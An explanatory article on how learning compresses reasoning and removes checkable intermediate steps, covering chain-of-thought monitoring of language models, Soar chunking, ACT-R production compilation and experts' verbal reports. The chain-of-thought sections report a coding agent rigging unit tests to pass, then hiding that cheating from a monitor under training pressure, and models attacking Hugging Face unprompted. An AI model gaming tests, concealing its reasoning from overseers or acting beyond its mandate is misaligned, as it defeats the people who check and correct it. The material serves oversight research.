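# Compressed reasoning in learned models and the loss of checkable intermediate steps

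## Written reasoning, and why overseers came to rely on it

Compression of reasoning is any learning that lets a system reach the same result with fewer explicit steps. A child who has added up sevens many times to find 7 × 8 eventually answers 56 without adding. Cognitive scientists have long built this effect into computer models of the mind, for instance through chunking, which turns the result of a solved subproblem into one new rule. Training can similarly lead a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer immediately where it used to write out intermediate steps.

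Compressed reasoning saves time and computing costs, but it also removes text that people had begun to read for signs of error or misconduct. Since about 2025, that text has become a main focus of AI safety monitoring, so its possible loss matters to developers, regulators and outside researchers.

### How a language model produces and uses text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations, and computes a new list for the next layer. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can perform only a limited number of operations that each depend on the one before.

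A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to a scratchpad. The model does the first part of a problem, writes down the result, and reads it back as input for the next part. An intermediate result is a written step if it appears in this text, and a latent step if the network computes it in its activations without writing it down.

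Chain of thought began as a way to get better answers, and its use for oversight came later. By 2022 researchers had found that models solved harder problems when prompted to write out their working. Developers then trained models to do this. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at the AI company OpenAI, writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 his team saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. The company released the first such "reasoning model", o1, in September 2024.

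The main training method is reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a task many times, a check scores each final result, and training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what each layer computes) so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In the pure form of this method, the contents of the chain of thought don't affect the score. Another common method, distillation, trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The student can learn to write out the steps if it is trained on the teacher's full working, or to do without them if it is trained only on the answers.

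A monitor, finally, is a person or model that reads another model's reasoning or actions for signs of trouble.

### What a checker can do with two partial products

To compute 47 × 36, long multiplication splits 36 into 6 and 30, then adds 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1410 to get 1692. One model might write out all these steps while another writes only 1692. Both are right, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it.

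The partial products become useful when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives 1682. A checker who sees only that number knows little more than that it is ten too low. The model may have carried 3 instead of 4 when it multiplied 47 by 6, and so added 272 to 1410. It may have got the other product wrong and added 282 to 1400. Or it may have got both products right and added them incorrectly. Each of these mistakes gives 1682, so the checker needs the written steps to find out which one occurred.

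The steps also let the checker recognise the method. A model could reach 1692 by computing 50 × 36 = 1800 and subtracting 3 × 36 = 108, or by recalling the answer from its training data. The intermediate results 282 and 1410 are evidence that it used long multiplication. Knowing the method helps the checker predict how the model will do on other problems, because a model that carries out long multiplication will probably also get 47 × 38 right, while one that has memorised a single product may not.

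Unlike arithmetic, much of the work that people now give to AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as file editors, is hard to redo from scratch. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of 10,000 lines of code by a superior programmer, which no human could realistically review by hand. OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a newer model's chain of thought while that model trained on coding tasks. The agent had to complete a partly written program so that it passed all its unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. Sometimes it rigged the tests instead, and it often wrote down the plan beforehand in words as blunt as "Let's hack". The monitor was far more effective when it could read the chain of thought, which revealed the agent's method, as well as the agent's actions.

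### Why the reasoning appears in the text

In July 2025, some forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made the case for this kind of oversight in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper gives necessity and propensity as two reasons why a model's reasoning may be available to read.

Some reasoning has to be written out because of the design of the transformer, the type of network underlying nearly all leading language models. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so early layers can work further on a late layer's result only if the model writes it out as a token and reads that token back in. The text therefore serves as working memory. A network might compute 282 and 1410 in its middle layers and still have enough layers left to add them. With two twenty-digit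 numbers, or a plan for a long programming job, it would run out of layers and have to write out some intermediate results.

Korbak and colleagues derive from this what they call the externalised reasoning property, which holds that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can by default understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on a habit that models pick up from training on human language. Nothing in the architecture prevents tokens from acquiring meanings that no human reader could decode.

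Propensity is the tendency to write reasoning out even when the task does not require it. A model that could give 1692 straight away may still set out both products because worked answers in its training did so. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk from November of that year, adds that models have difficulty suppressing information even when instructed to. Further training can change this habit, so it is a weaker guarantee than an architectural limit. The position paper notes that a length penalty, a term in the training reward that favours shorter chains of thought, might cause a model to skip important steps. It also says that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far is due to necessity and how much to propensity.

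Overseers have a further reason to read a reasoning model's chain of thought. An ordinary chatbot's written working is under the same training pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. But outcome-based training of a reasoning model scores the final result and leaves the chain of thought, like the activations, largely alone. The chain of thought can therefore contain material, such as a plan to cheat, that the model has been trained to keep out of its answers.

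*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may need its chain of thought to complete a task without needing it for the part of the reasoning that a monitor is meant to check. In the paper's example, a model making a medical diagnosis may have to write out conversions of laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's age affects the decision within a single forward pass and leaves no trace in the text.

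They therefore replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. The lowest level covers tasks that the model can solve without writing anything. At the next level, the model needs the text to reach its answer. At the third, it needs the text to process the particular property that the monitor is looking for, and at the top, processing that property takes several forward passes in a row. On a difficult diagnosis task, they found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the chain of thought was necessary, but the text almost never mentioned it. They expect monitoring to work at the top of the scale, but this is still a hypothesis.

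### From useful finding to safety measure

Korbak and colleagues recommended adding chain-of-thought monitoring to other safeguards. They asked developers to measure how well it works on their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a system.

Overseers have since come to rely more heavily on written reasoning. OpenAI runs a monitor that reads the chains of thought, messages and actions of the coding agents its staff use. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, less than 0.1% of the traffic falls outside the monitor's coverage. Investigators have also used chains of thought after incidents. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford as saying that reading the models'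 chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer a specified property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor is shown. In the same paper, OpenAI says it expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

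That expectation had already led to a public dispute in September, when reports that OpenAI's Astra model did more of its computing between written tokens drew strong objections from safety researchers. Constantin (2026) observed in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the critics and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the same 2025 position paper.

### Compressed, concealed and unfaithful reasoning

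A monitor can fail to find the steps it needs for several quite different reasons, and public discussion often runs them together.

Reasoning may be compressed. The model writes 1692 without the partial products because it has learned to reach the answer within its layers. The text is shorter but contains nothing false, and this can happen without any pressure on the model to hide anything.

Reasoning may instead be concealed, meaning that the model has learned to write text that hides the relevant part from a reader. This happened in OpenAI's coding experiments when researchers lowered the agent's reward each time the monitor flagged its chain of thought. The agent cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one published example, the agent wrote at length about whether a function should increase a counter, then altered the test so that it would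 always pass. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, and one that also saw the edits could have caught some of this cheating. The training pressure is enough to explain such text, whether or not the model has anything like an intention.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that, as of March 2026, models seemed to have limited control over what they write in their reasoning. The company's November work suggests that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each increase that control.

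Lastly, the written reasoning may never have matched the computation. A model might recall 1692 and then write 282 + 1410 underneath because that is what a worked answer looks like. Every line is correct, but none of it helped produce the result. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning is also less faithful when it omits something that influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer, and in 11.8% of them neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

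Tests can separate these cases to some extent. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, compare how probable a model's answer is after its own chain of thought with how probable it is after they interfere with that chain:

- They remove the chain. If the answer stays just as probable, the model did not need the text, which suggests reasoning written to fit a conclusion already reached.
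- They paraphrase it. If the probability drops, the model was relying on the exact wording, as it would with a code.
- They swap in reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task. If the answer survives, the model is computing behind the text and ignoring what the words say.

Each comparison yields a score between −1 and 1. For removal, with p the probability of the answer after the original chain and q the probability without it, the score is

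(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the score is about 0.96, so the chain contributed substantially to the answer. When p and q are equal, the score is zero. The researchers tried the tests on models trained to show each fault, for example by putting the correct answer in the prompt or by rewriting the reasoning with a fixed codebook, and the scores distinguished the faults.

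The match with the categories above is imperfect. A code can develop without being meant to conceal anything. More importantly, compression can make faithful text unfaithful even if the wording stays the same. A model that once needed to write 282 and 1410 may learn to multiply within its layers and keep writing them when it no longer needs to. It would then score as low on the removal test as a model that had never used the written products.

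### The argument about compression and oversight

The concern about compression can be put as an argument with three premises.

1. Training compresses repeated reasoning.
2. The compressed form leaves out steps that used to be written.
3. Oversight depended on those steps, and nothing else supplies what they supplied.

Therefore oversight weakens.

The premise about training concerns what ordinary learning does, so an experiment designed to remove the intermediate steps only partly supports it. Developers do have a motive to remove them. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and that this length has led researchers to build models that carry out their reasoning steps in activations instead.

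Compressed reasoning can leave out a step in different ways. The model might stop writing the number 282 but still compute it as a latent step in a middle layer, or it might now reach 1692 by a route that never produces 282. A model may also keep writing steps that it no longer uses, so the text looks complete but is no longer evidence of how the model reached its answer.

The last premise contains two claims, and either could be false on its own. The first is that oversight depended on the particular steps that went missing. Monitoring for sabotage becomes much harder when a model stops writing out its plans, but only slightly harder when it stops writing out its multiplication. The second is that there is no substitute for the missing steps. A monitor that caught the same faults from actions alone would count against this claim, as would a reliable way of reading 282 out of the activations,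 or a model that could accurately reconstruct its working on request.

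## How Soar and ACT-R turn repeated reasoning into single rules

The claims that training compresses repeated reasoning and drops steps from it are easiest to check in systems whose reasoning people can read before and after the systems learn, such as Soar and ACT-R. Both are cognitive architectures, programs that model the fixed machinery of the human mind and that researchers use to build models of particular tasks. Both have a built-in mechanism, called chunking in Soar and production compilation in ACT-R, that turns a series of steps into one rule.

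### Production rules and working memory

A production rule has the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN take these actions". Working memory contains the facts the system is currently using, and a rule can fire when its conditions match some of them. Firing changes working memory, which allows other rules to match. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, treats each firing as one step of cognition.

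His example is a set of twelve rules for adding numbers in columns. For 614 + 438 + 683, one rule sets the goal of working through the columns, another selects the rightmost column and sets a running total to zero, and others add the digits 4, 8 and 3. The running total goes from 4 to 12 to 15, and another rule writes down 5 and carries 1. Working memory briefly holds the 12, which isn't part of the answer, and anyone who pauses the program at that point can read it. Working memory serves roughly the same purpose as a language model's chain of thought, since later steps and people can both read earlier results there.

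In Soar, each working-memory element consists of an object, an attribute and a value. For example, (P1 ^left 47) records that the left-hand number of problem P1 is 47.

### A chunk for 47 × 36

John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell described chunking in Soar in 1986. Current versions generalise differently but go through the same main stages. The Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning* describes these stages in detail.

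Suppose a Soar agent has to multiply 47 by 36 and has no rule that gives the product. This is an impasse. Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate workspace for the subgoal of getting past the impasse. The state above it, which contains the original problem, is the superstate. Rules for long multiplication now fire in the substate:

| Rule | What it reads | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 36 (superstate) | 30 and 6 (substate) |
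| Multiply by units | 47 (superstate), 6 (substate) | 282 (substate) |
| Multiply by tens | 47 (superstate), 30 (substate) | 1410 (substate) |
| Add | 282 and 1410 (substate) | 1692 as a total (substate) |
| Return | the total (substate), the problem (superstate) | 1692 as the problem's product (superstate) |

The last rule creates a result, an element that the substate's reasoning attaches to the superstate. Soar builds a new rule as soon as a result appears.

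Soar finds the new rule's conditions by working backwards from the result, a process called backtracing. If a rule in the chain read a fact from the superstate, that fact becomes a condition. If it read a fact from the substate, Soar goes back to the rule that created the fact and examines that rule's conditions in the same way. For 47 × 36, the total leads back to the partial products 282 and 1410. Those lead to 47, 6 and 30, and the 6 and 30 lead to 36. The new rule's conditions therefore describe a multiplication problem with 47 on the left and 36 on the right. Soar leaves out any rule that fired in the substate without contributing to the result.

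Soar then replaces constants with variables where it safely can. The label P1 becomes a variable, so the new rule will apply to any problem object with the right numbers. The numbers themselves have to stay. When a rule in the middle of the chain calculates something with an arithmetic function, Soar fixes the values that went into the function, because a later rule may have depended on what came out. The manual's example is a rule that returns the sum of two numbers only if it is less than 5. Soar's rule language cannot express "these two numbers add up to less than 5" as a condition, so the only safe chunk is one for the particular numbers. The finished rule is:

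IF a multiplication problem has 47 on the left and 36 on the right, THEN its product is 1692.

Soar stores this rule with the others. The next time the agent meets 47 × 36, the chunk fires immediately and no impasse occurs. Several working-memory elements therefore never appear again for this problem:

- the 30 and 6 into which the agent split 36
- the partial products 282 and 1410
- the total of 1692 in the substate, before the agent copied it to the problem
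- the substate itself and its link to the problem above.

Given 47 × 38, the agent still reaches an impasse. It works through long multiplication, with the partial product 1410 (47 × 30) appearing in working memory again, and learns another chunk.

Soar can also build new chunks from existing ones. If an agent multiplies to find the price of an order of goods, Soar can trace back through the multiplication chunk once it has the price, and learn a rule that goes directly from the order to the price. That rule also leaves out 1692. According to Soar's manual, some agents compress hundreds of rule firings into one this way.

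### What the conditions of a chunk retain

An agent learns much more general rules if it looks up arithmetic facts instead of calculating them. The manual describes an agent that subtracts using a table of facts in the superstate. In Soar 9.4, this agent learned 1,263 rules, one of which applied only if the current column had 0 above 7 and the next two columns had 0 and 5 on top. In version 9.6, it learns eight rules. The counterpart of the old rule uses variables for the digits and requires only that the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, the next top digit is less than one, and the top digit after that is at least one. It covers any borrowing across a single zero.

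The newer version can do this because it records which variables in different rules refer to the same thing. Two variables count as the same if one rule wrote the value that the other read. If two conditions both match a value of 3 but the rules don't connect them, Soar gives them separate variables. If a rule in the chain requires a particular constant, Soar keeps it.

This subtraction rule keeps some of the intermediate steps. The old rule lists the facts 10 − 1 = 9 and 5 − 1 = 4 among its conditions, and the new rule lists the same facts with variables in place of the digits, so a reader can see that the rule borrows. The rule includes these facts because the agent read them from the superstate. If the multiplication agent had looked up 47 × 6 in a similar table there, its chunk would also have had a condition for the partial product. A chunk omits what existed only in the substate, so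 how much it leaves out depends partly on where the agent's designer chose to store intermediate facts.

### From dialling a number to production compilation

ACT-R comes from John Anderson's work on how people acquire skills. He revised his earlier ACT* architecture in 1993. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) explains that the R stands for "rational", from his assumption that human memory and decision-making are close to optimal for the tasks people commonly face. These architectures separate declarative memory, which stores facts, from procedural memory, which stores production rules. In ACT-R, a "chunk" is one of those facts and is unrelated to Soar's chunks. A beginner's instructions start out as facts. General-purpose rules retrieve them and carry them out one at a time, which is slow.

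In the 1982 theory, two processes speed this up. Anderson illustrates them with two rules for dialling a telephone number, one that dials the first digit and one that dials the digit after the one just dialled. Composition merges rules that fire in sequence, giving a rule that dials the first digit and then the second. The number must still be in working memory for this rule to work. Proceduralisation removes that need by writing the retrieved fact into the rule. If the number is Mary's, 432-2815, the result is:

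IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 4 and then 3.

With further practice, the rule dials all seven digits. It can dial only Mary's number, whereas the original two rules could dial any number. The number may also remain in declarative memory as a fact, although people sometimes stop using the fact and forget it.

Anderson drew on recordings of a student thinking aloud over geometry proofs. On the first problem that called for the side-angle-side postulate, the student recited its wording, matched each part to the diagram, lost track and went back to the text. After four more problems, the student named the postulate almost at once, without reciting it. Composition explains why the student became faster and matched the postulate in a single step, and proceduralisation explains why the recital stopped. One student's transcript illustrates the theory more than it tests it, but it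 shows that spoken steps can disappear through ordinary practice.

Merging any rules that happen to fire in sequence can produce useless ones. A child doing sums in class might hear the teacher's footsteps between two steps of an addition, and composition would then create a rule linking the addition to the teacher's approach. Anderson therefore restricted merging to rules that share a goal structure. The mechanism still produced faulty rules, some of which made the program loop endlessly or stop too early, and he later abandoned composition, partly for lack of empirical evidence.

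Its replacement is production compilation, which Niels Taatgen developed with Anderson. Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation* (2003), explain it with three rules for adding three numbers:

- Rule 1 requests the sum of the first two numbers from declarative memory.
- Rule 2 takes the retrieved sum and requests its sum with the third number.
- Rule 3 gives the retrieved total as the answer.

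An ACT-R rule may make at most one retrieval from declarative memory, and a merged rule has to obey the same limit. When Rules 1 and 2 fire on 1, 2 and 3, ACT-R deletes the request in Rule 1 and the condition in Rule 2 that waits for the reply, and puts the retrieved fact in their place:

IF the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, THEN request the sum of 3 and the third number.

Merging this with Rule 3 gives a rule that answers 6 as soon as the numbers to be added are 1, 2 and 3.

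The partial sum of 1 and 2 disappears in stages. It first passes through working memory. After one merger, it is a constant in the text of a rule, where it is still easy to read. After the next merger, the resulting rule no longer contains it. The same would happen in long multiplication. An intermediate rule would contain 282, the product of 47 and 6, but the rule that takes 47 × 36 to 1692 would not.

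Taatgen and Lee argue that the older mechanisms of ACT* and Soar could have learned one rule for adding any three numbers in a single step, which people cannot do even after long practice. Production compilation only makes rules more specific, so it is useful in situations that come up often. They suggest that people probably learn the sum of 1, 2 and 3 as a unit but not the sum of 9, 3 and 4. On this account, people still work through the steps of an unfamiliar problem even when they have compressed familiar ones of the same type.

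They tested the mechanism on a simplified air traffic control game in which players land planes according to the wind and the state of the runways. Their model began with general rules and the game's instructions, stored as facts, but no rules specific to the game. They compared it with data from 65 undergraduates over ten trials of ten minutes each. With ACT-R's parameters at their default values, the number of planes landed per trial rose in much the same way for the model and the students (r² = 0.97). The fit was looser for individual keystrokes in landing a plane (r² = 0.87), and the model was too slow at moving planes between holding levels. Any two learning curves that climb quickly and then flatten will correlate well, so the agreement is weaker evidence for this particular mechanism than it appears. The researchers also gave the model a complete strategy, which the students had to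 work out for themselves.

One learned rule shows another way compression can make reasoning harder to follow. In the instructions, a player who has selected a plane presses Enter and then looks at the wind direction. The compiled rule presses Enter and moves the eyes to the point (200, 50) on the screen, but it contains no reference to wind. A reader can see exactly what the rule does but needs the original instructions to know why.

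### When the merged rule takes over

Learning a merged rule does not delete the rules it came from. They compete, and ACT-R chooses between them by utility, an estimate of how well each rule has paid off. The course notes *Introduction to ACT R* give the current update, which ACT-R applies to every recently fired rule when a reward arrives:

U ← U + a(R − dt − U)

Here U is the rule's utility, R is the reward, dt is the time between the rule's firing and the reward, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each reward moves the utility partway towards R − dt, so a rule that leads to the same reward sooner ends up with a higher utility.

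With a reward of 10, a learning rate of 0.2 and no intermediate mergers, the utility of Rule 1 settles at 9 if it fires one second before the answer. The fully merged rule takes only about 0.05 seconds, so its utility would settle at 9.95. But in current ACT-R a new rule normally starts with a utility of zero. Each time the old rules repeat the sequence and recreate the merged rule, its utility moves towards that of its parent, Rule 1. It reaches 1.8 after one repetition, 8.03 after ten and 8.90 after twenty. Repetition alone would bring it close to 9 but never above. However, selection is noisy, so a rule with slightly lower utility sometimes fires. Once the merged rule fires and receives a reward of its own, its utility rises from 8.90 to 9.11, and from then on it is usually selected.

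Older versions of ACT-R used U = PG − C, where P is the proportion of attempts that succeed, G is the value of the goal and C is the average time taken. *Proceduralization in ACT-R*, which documents one of those versions, adds a penalty to C for each new rule, so there too the merged rule started with a lower utility and had to perform well before it was favored. Both formulas reward success and speed, but neither rewards leaving an intermediate result where someone can read it. Subtracting C works much like a length penalty on a chain of thought.

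### The power law of practice

Newell and Rosenbloom had a broader regularity in mind when they proposed chunking in 1981. Across a wide range of human tasks, from reaction-time experiments to solving problems, the time to perform a task falls with practice roughly as

T = B·N^(−α)

where T is the time on the Nth attempt, B is the time on the first attempt, and α is a positive number that sets how fast performance improves. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. If the first attempt takes 10 seconds and α is 0.3, the tenth takes about 5 seconds, the hundredth about 2.5 and the thousandth about 1.3. Each halving of the time takes ten times as much practice as the last.

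Such a common pattern suggested to them a common mechanism. In their account, people acquire chunks at a steady rate, but improvement slows, without ever quite stopping, because later chunks are useful less often. Small patterns recur constantly, so a learner picks them up early and keeps using them. Larger patterns combine smaller ones in many possible ways, and any particular combination comes up rarely. A child who learns 7 × 6 will use it in many multiplications, whereas 47 × 36 may not come up again for years.

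Composition alone would speed up performance too quickly. If each round leaves a fraction f of the rules, a task that took K rules takes K·f^n after n rounds. With f = ½, 64 rules shrink to one in six rounds. One round per attempt would make the decline exponential, and the learner would run out of rules to merge almost immediately. Anderson notes that composition may not keep pace with practice. One round per tenfold increase in practice would give a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, as in the example above.

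Programs that chunk reproduce the curve. An early one, applied to a reaction-time task with 1,023 alternatives, needed fewer cycles with practice, and its practice curves followed a power law. *Rule Learning and the Power Law* compares a Soar model of a scheduling task with 14 people doing the same task. The general fit was good, though the task was easier for the model, which also improved faster. Under the model, the irregularities in individual practice curves result from chunking, whereas a smooth formula would treat them as random noise.

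The power law supports the idea that practice changes how people and programs work, but it is poor evidence that practice removes steps, because a learner could also speed up by carrying out the same steps faster. Anderson's theory includes such a process. Each successful use strengthens a rule, and the expected time to select a rule is inversely proportional to its strength. Response times would fall in either case, so researchers have to look for an intermediate result directly to know whether it still occurs.

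### Overgeneral and expensive chunks

A chunk is overgeneral if it applies in situations where the original reasoning would not have happened. Many of the causes involve Soar leaving out something the original reasoning depended on.

One thing a chunk can omit is knowledge about which option to try first. Soar agents often have several possible actions, called operators, and separate rules that rank them. Kim and Rosenbloom (1993) explain the traditional view that such control rules should affect only how quickly the agent finds a result, not whether the result is correct. Chunking therefore leaves them out, which makes the new rule more general. But designers sometimes put essential checks into the ranking. Suppose an agent that advises on computer faults has a rule that ranks wiping the disk last, so that it recommends a wipe only after ruling out everything else. Once it has done this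 for one fault, the resulting chunk could go straight from that type of fault to wiping the disk, without requiring that milder repairs have failed. Soar can also trace back through the ranking rules, but this setting is off by default because it slows the program down and not every agent needs it.

Checks for the absence of something cause a similar problem. A rule in the substate might fire only if the substate contains no record of a conflict. Soar cannot generally work out which facts in the superstate explain why the record is missing, so it ignores the condition. A filter can reject chunks that depend on such reasoning, but it too is off by default, because many agents use absence checks harmlessly and some would learn nothing with the filter on. In both cases the learned rule can lose a safeguard as well as an intermediate value. Soar does detect when an agent has chosen between operators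 at random, and it then declines to add the rule because the same reasoning might give a different result next time.

ACT-R can also learn overgeneral rules. In the air traffic game, a DC-10 may use the short runway only in some weather. A model that retrieves one successful landing from memory and copies it can end up with a rule that omits the weather and always sends DC-10s to the short runway. Taatgen and Lee attribute the error to the strategy of copying past successes, not to the compilation mechanism.

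Mistakes of this kind are harder to fix once they are in a rule. Anderson imagines a gullible child who hears that wanting something means it has happened. If the child stores this as a fact, it will soon conflict with other knowledge, and the child can mark it as false. If the child stores it as a production rule, it would control behaviour directly, so the child would treat any goal as achieved as soon as they adopted it. Anderson therefore thought that new knowledge should enter as facts and become rules only through use.

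Chunks can also slow Soar down. Before a rule fires, Soar has to find a combination of working-memory elements that satisfies all the rule's conditions. If each of five conditions could match any of ten elements, there are up to 100,000 combinations. The conditions usually restrict one another, so the program can discard most of these early, but many may remain if the chunk is long and the objects it tests have many values for the same attribute. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed in 1990 that such chunks could make matching so slow that an agent took longer after learning than before. They proposed restricting the rule language so that each attribute could have only one value at a time.

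Kim and Rosenbloom link this extra matching work to the missing control rules. In the original reasoning, control rules steered the agent down a promising path. Without them, the matcher may have to explore alternatives that the agent never needed to consider. Researchers later identified the stages of chunking that made rules slow to match, and after they changed those stages, learning consistently reduced the time taken in the domains they tried. Fewer steps don't necessarily mean less work, because a system can replace many quick, visible steps with one slow step whose internal search is hidden.

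### What an inspector can still read

Someone who inspects a Soar agent after it has learned the multiplication chunk can at least read the chunk, which is in the same language as the rules that people wrote. Its conditions show exactly when it will fire, and its action shows what it will do. For 47 × 36, the inspector can check the answer with a calculator and see that the rule will not help with 47 × 38. However, the chunk does not show whether the agent once used long multiplication or computed 50 × 36 and subtracted 108.

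Soar can also keep a record of how it derived each rule. According to the manual page for Soar's *explain* command, the record includes every rule firing that contributed to a chunk, the values each firing matched, and the connections between firings. The page's example is a chunk with 14 conditions and two actions, from an agent that moves blocks with a gripper. The record shows that this chunk summarises five rule firings, which a user can open one at a time. For each condition, the display shows whether the fact came from a higher-level state or, if not, which earlier firing created it. The user can switch between a view with variables and a view with the actual values, such as the block the agent was about to pick up. For the multiplication chunk, the view with actual values would show 282 and 1410.

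The record's statistics also show whether the reasoning tested for the absence of something in the substate and whether Soar had to repair the rule's conditions to make them valid. Either can signal that a chunk is too general or too specific. The manual includes a command that shows where the limits on a variable's value came from, but the developers have not yet implemented it.

Soar has long been able to keep such records. Its earlier source code could copy each chunk's conditions and actions, together with the rules it had traced back through and the superstate facts that those rules tested. The code of Soar (2012) includes a programmer's note from May 1994 about a fix to this feature. Recording was off by default, as it still is, so a user has to turn it on for all rules or for particular ones. A chunk that forms while recording is off has no detailed record. Chunking itself is also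 off by default. The computing overhead of recording is not much of an obstacle, since Soar's developers report that they often record every chunk while debugging.

A record describes only the occasion on which Soar learned the rule. The record for 47 × 36 covers every use of its chunk, because the chunk applies to no other numbers. The general subtraction rule may fire on thousands of problems, but its record contains the intermediate digits for only one. For the others, an inspector can put the new digits into the recorded rules and work through the steps by hand.

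An inspector can also block the chunk, run the problem again and compare the answers, because the original rules stay in memory after chunking. Under the Soar manual's definition of a correct chunk, an agent that is prevented from firing the chunk should hit the impasse again, go through the original reasoning and reach the same result. A different answer means that the chunk or the agent's knowledge needs attention. If the answers match, the inspector can find all the steps in working memory, including 282 and 1410.

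ACT-R offers less help of this kind, although its general rules also survive compilation and a modeller can run them without the merged rule. An inspector can again read the old method and the new shortcut separately, whereas training a neural network changes the same weights that produced the original steps.

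## Skilled people and expert systems that cannot give their reasons

Soar and ACT-R keep their original rules, so an inspector can recover the missing steps by running those rules again. People who have practised a skill for years often cannot recover the steps behind what they do. Users of early expert systems, which advised on a specialist subject by applying rules written with the help of its practitioners, could not recover the steps behind the advice either. In both cases someone came to need the steps, such as a trainee surgeon, a medical student or a physician with an unusual patient.

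### What people can report about their own thinking

The geometry student in Anderson's recordings stopped reciting the postulate after a few problems. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, explain why practised steps drop out of speech. In their model, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to and has room for perhaps four familiar items. A person who thinks aloud puts some of those items into words. Some items also pass into long-term memory, and the person may be able to recall them later. People cannot report anything that never enters short-term memory, either during the task or afterwards.

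Their example is mental arithmetic. An adult who adds 3 and 4 recalls the answer from memory and can report the two numbers and the 7, but nothing in between. Multiplying 17 by 45 takes longer. Short-term memory might first hold the 3 carried from 7 × 5, then 315 (7 × 45), and finally 765. Someone thinking aloud could mention any of these. A person who multiplied 17 by 45 every day would presumably come to recall 765 directly, and would no longer have the 315 to report.

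Ericsson and Simon compare an automated mental process to a compiled computer program. An interpreter runs a program's instructions one at a time, while a compiler translates them beforehand into code that the machine can run directly. Once automated, a mental process typically runs about ten times faster, and its intermediate products no longer pass through short-term memory.

According to Ericsson and Simon, people who are asked about steps they never attended to infer an answer instead of remembering one. They say this accounts for many of the inaccurate reports that critics had used to dismiss verbal evidence altogether. A person can also answer yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything about the task, so an unprompted mention of X during the task is better evidence. A general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", is riskier still,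 because the answer may come from the person's ideas about how one ought to do them.

### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Surgical training depends on experts describing what they do. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) tested how complete those descriptions are. The researchers filmed three colorectal surgeons, whom their department regarded as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy to residents who only watched. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible.

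After the procedure, each surgeon described it again from memory. An investigator then took them through a cognitive task analysis, a series of structured interviews that used the film to ask about each decision. From these interviews the researchers compiled a list of 26 essential steps and 14 decisions, and they checked the teaching transcripts against it:

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
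|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

A surgeon got credit in the third column only for describing how to carry out a step. One decision on the list is how hard the surgeon can push the instrument without causing harm. A resident can see the surgeon push and then stop, but can't see what made the surgeon stop.

The study is small, and a single analyst carried out the interviews. The list of steps also came from the same three surgeons, so it would lack any step that none of them could recall even under questioning. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught the procedure on film, and the list of steps was better because interviews with three other surgeons contributed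 to it. On average, the teachers omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

A surgeon might leave a step out of an explanation because it seems obvious or because the resident can see it, rather than because it has become automatic. The instruction to be thorough makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In the cricothyrotomy study's interviews, the experts described 44% of the 46 items on the list unprompted and 66% with prompting. Questioning therefore recovered some of the missing knowledge, but a third of the list never came up. Ericsson and Simon's account is a reason for some caution about the recovered items, since a surgeon pressed to explain a movement may be working out what they must have done rather than remembering it.

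Even so, the recovered steps seem to help learners. Clark reports in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare* that teaching based on such interviews increases learning by an average of 45% compared with teaching based on the usual ways of analysing a task. But the method is slow. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that the colonoscopy analysis alone took about 30 hours.

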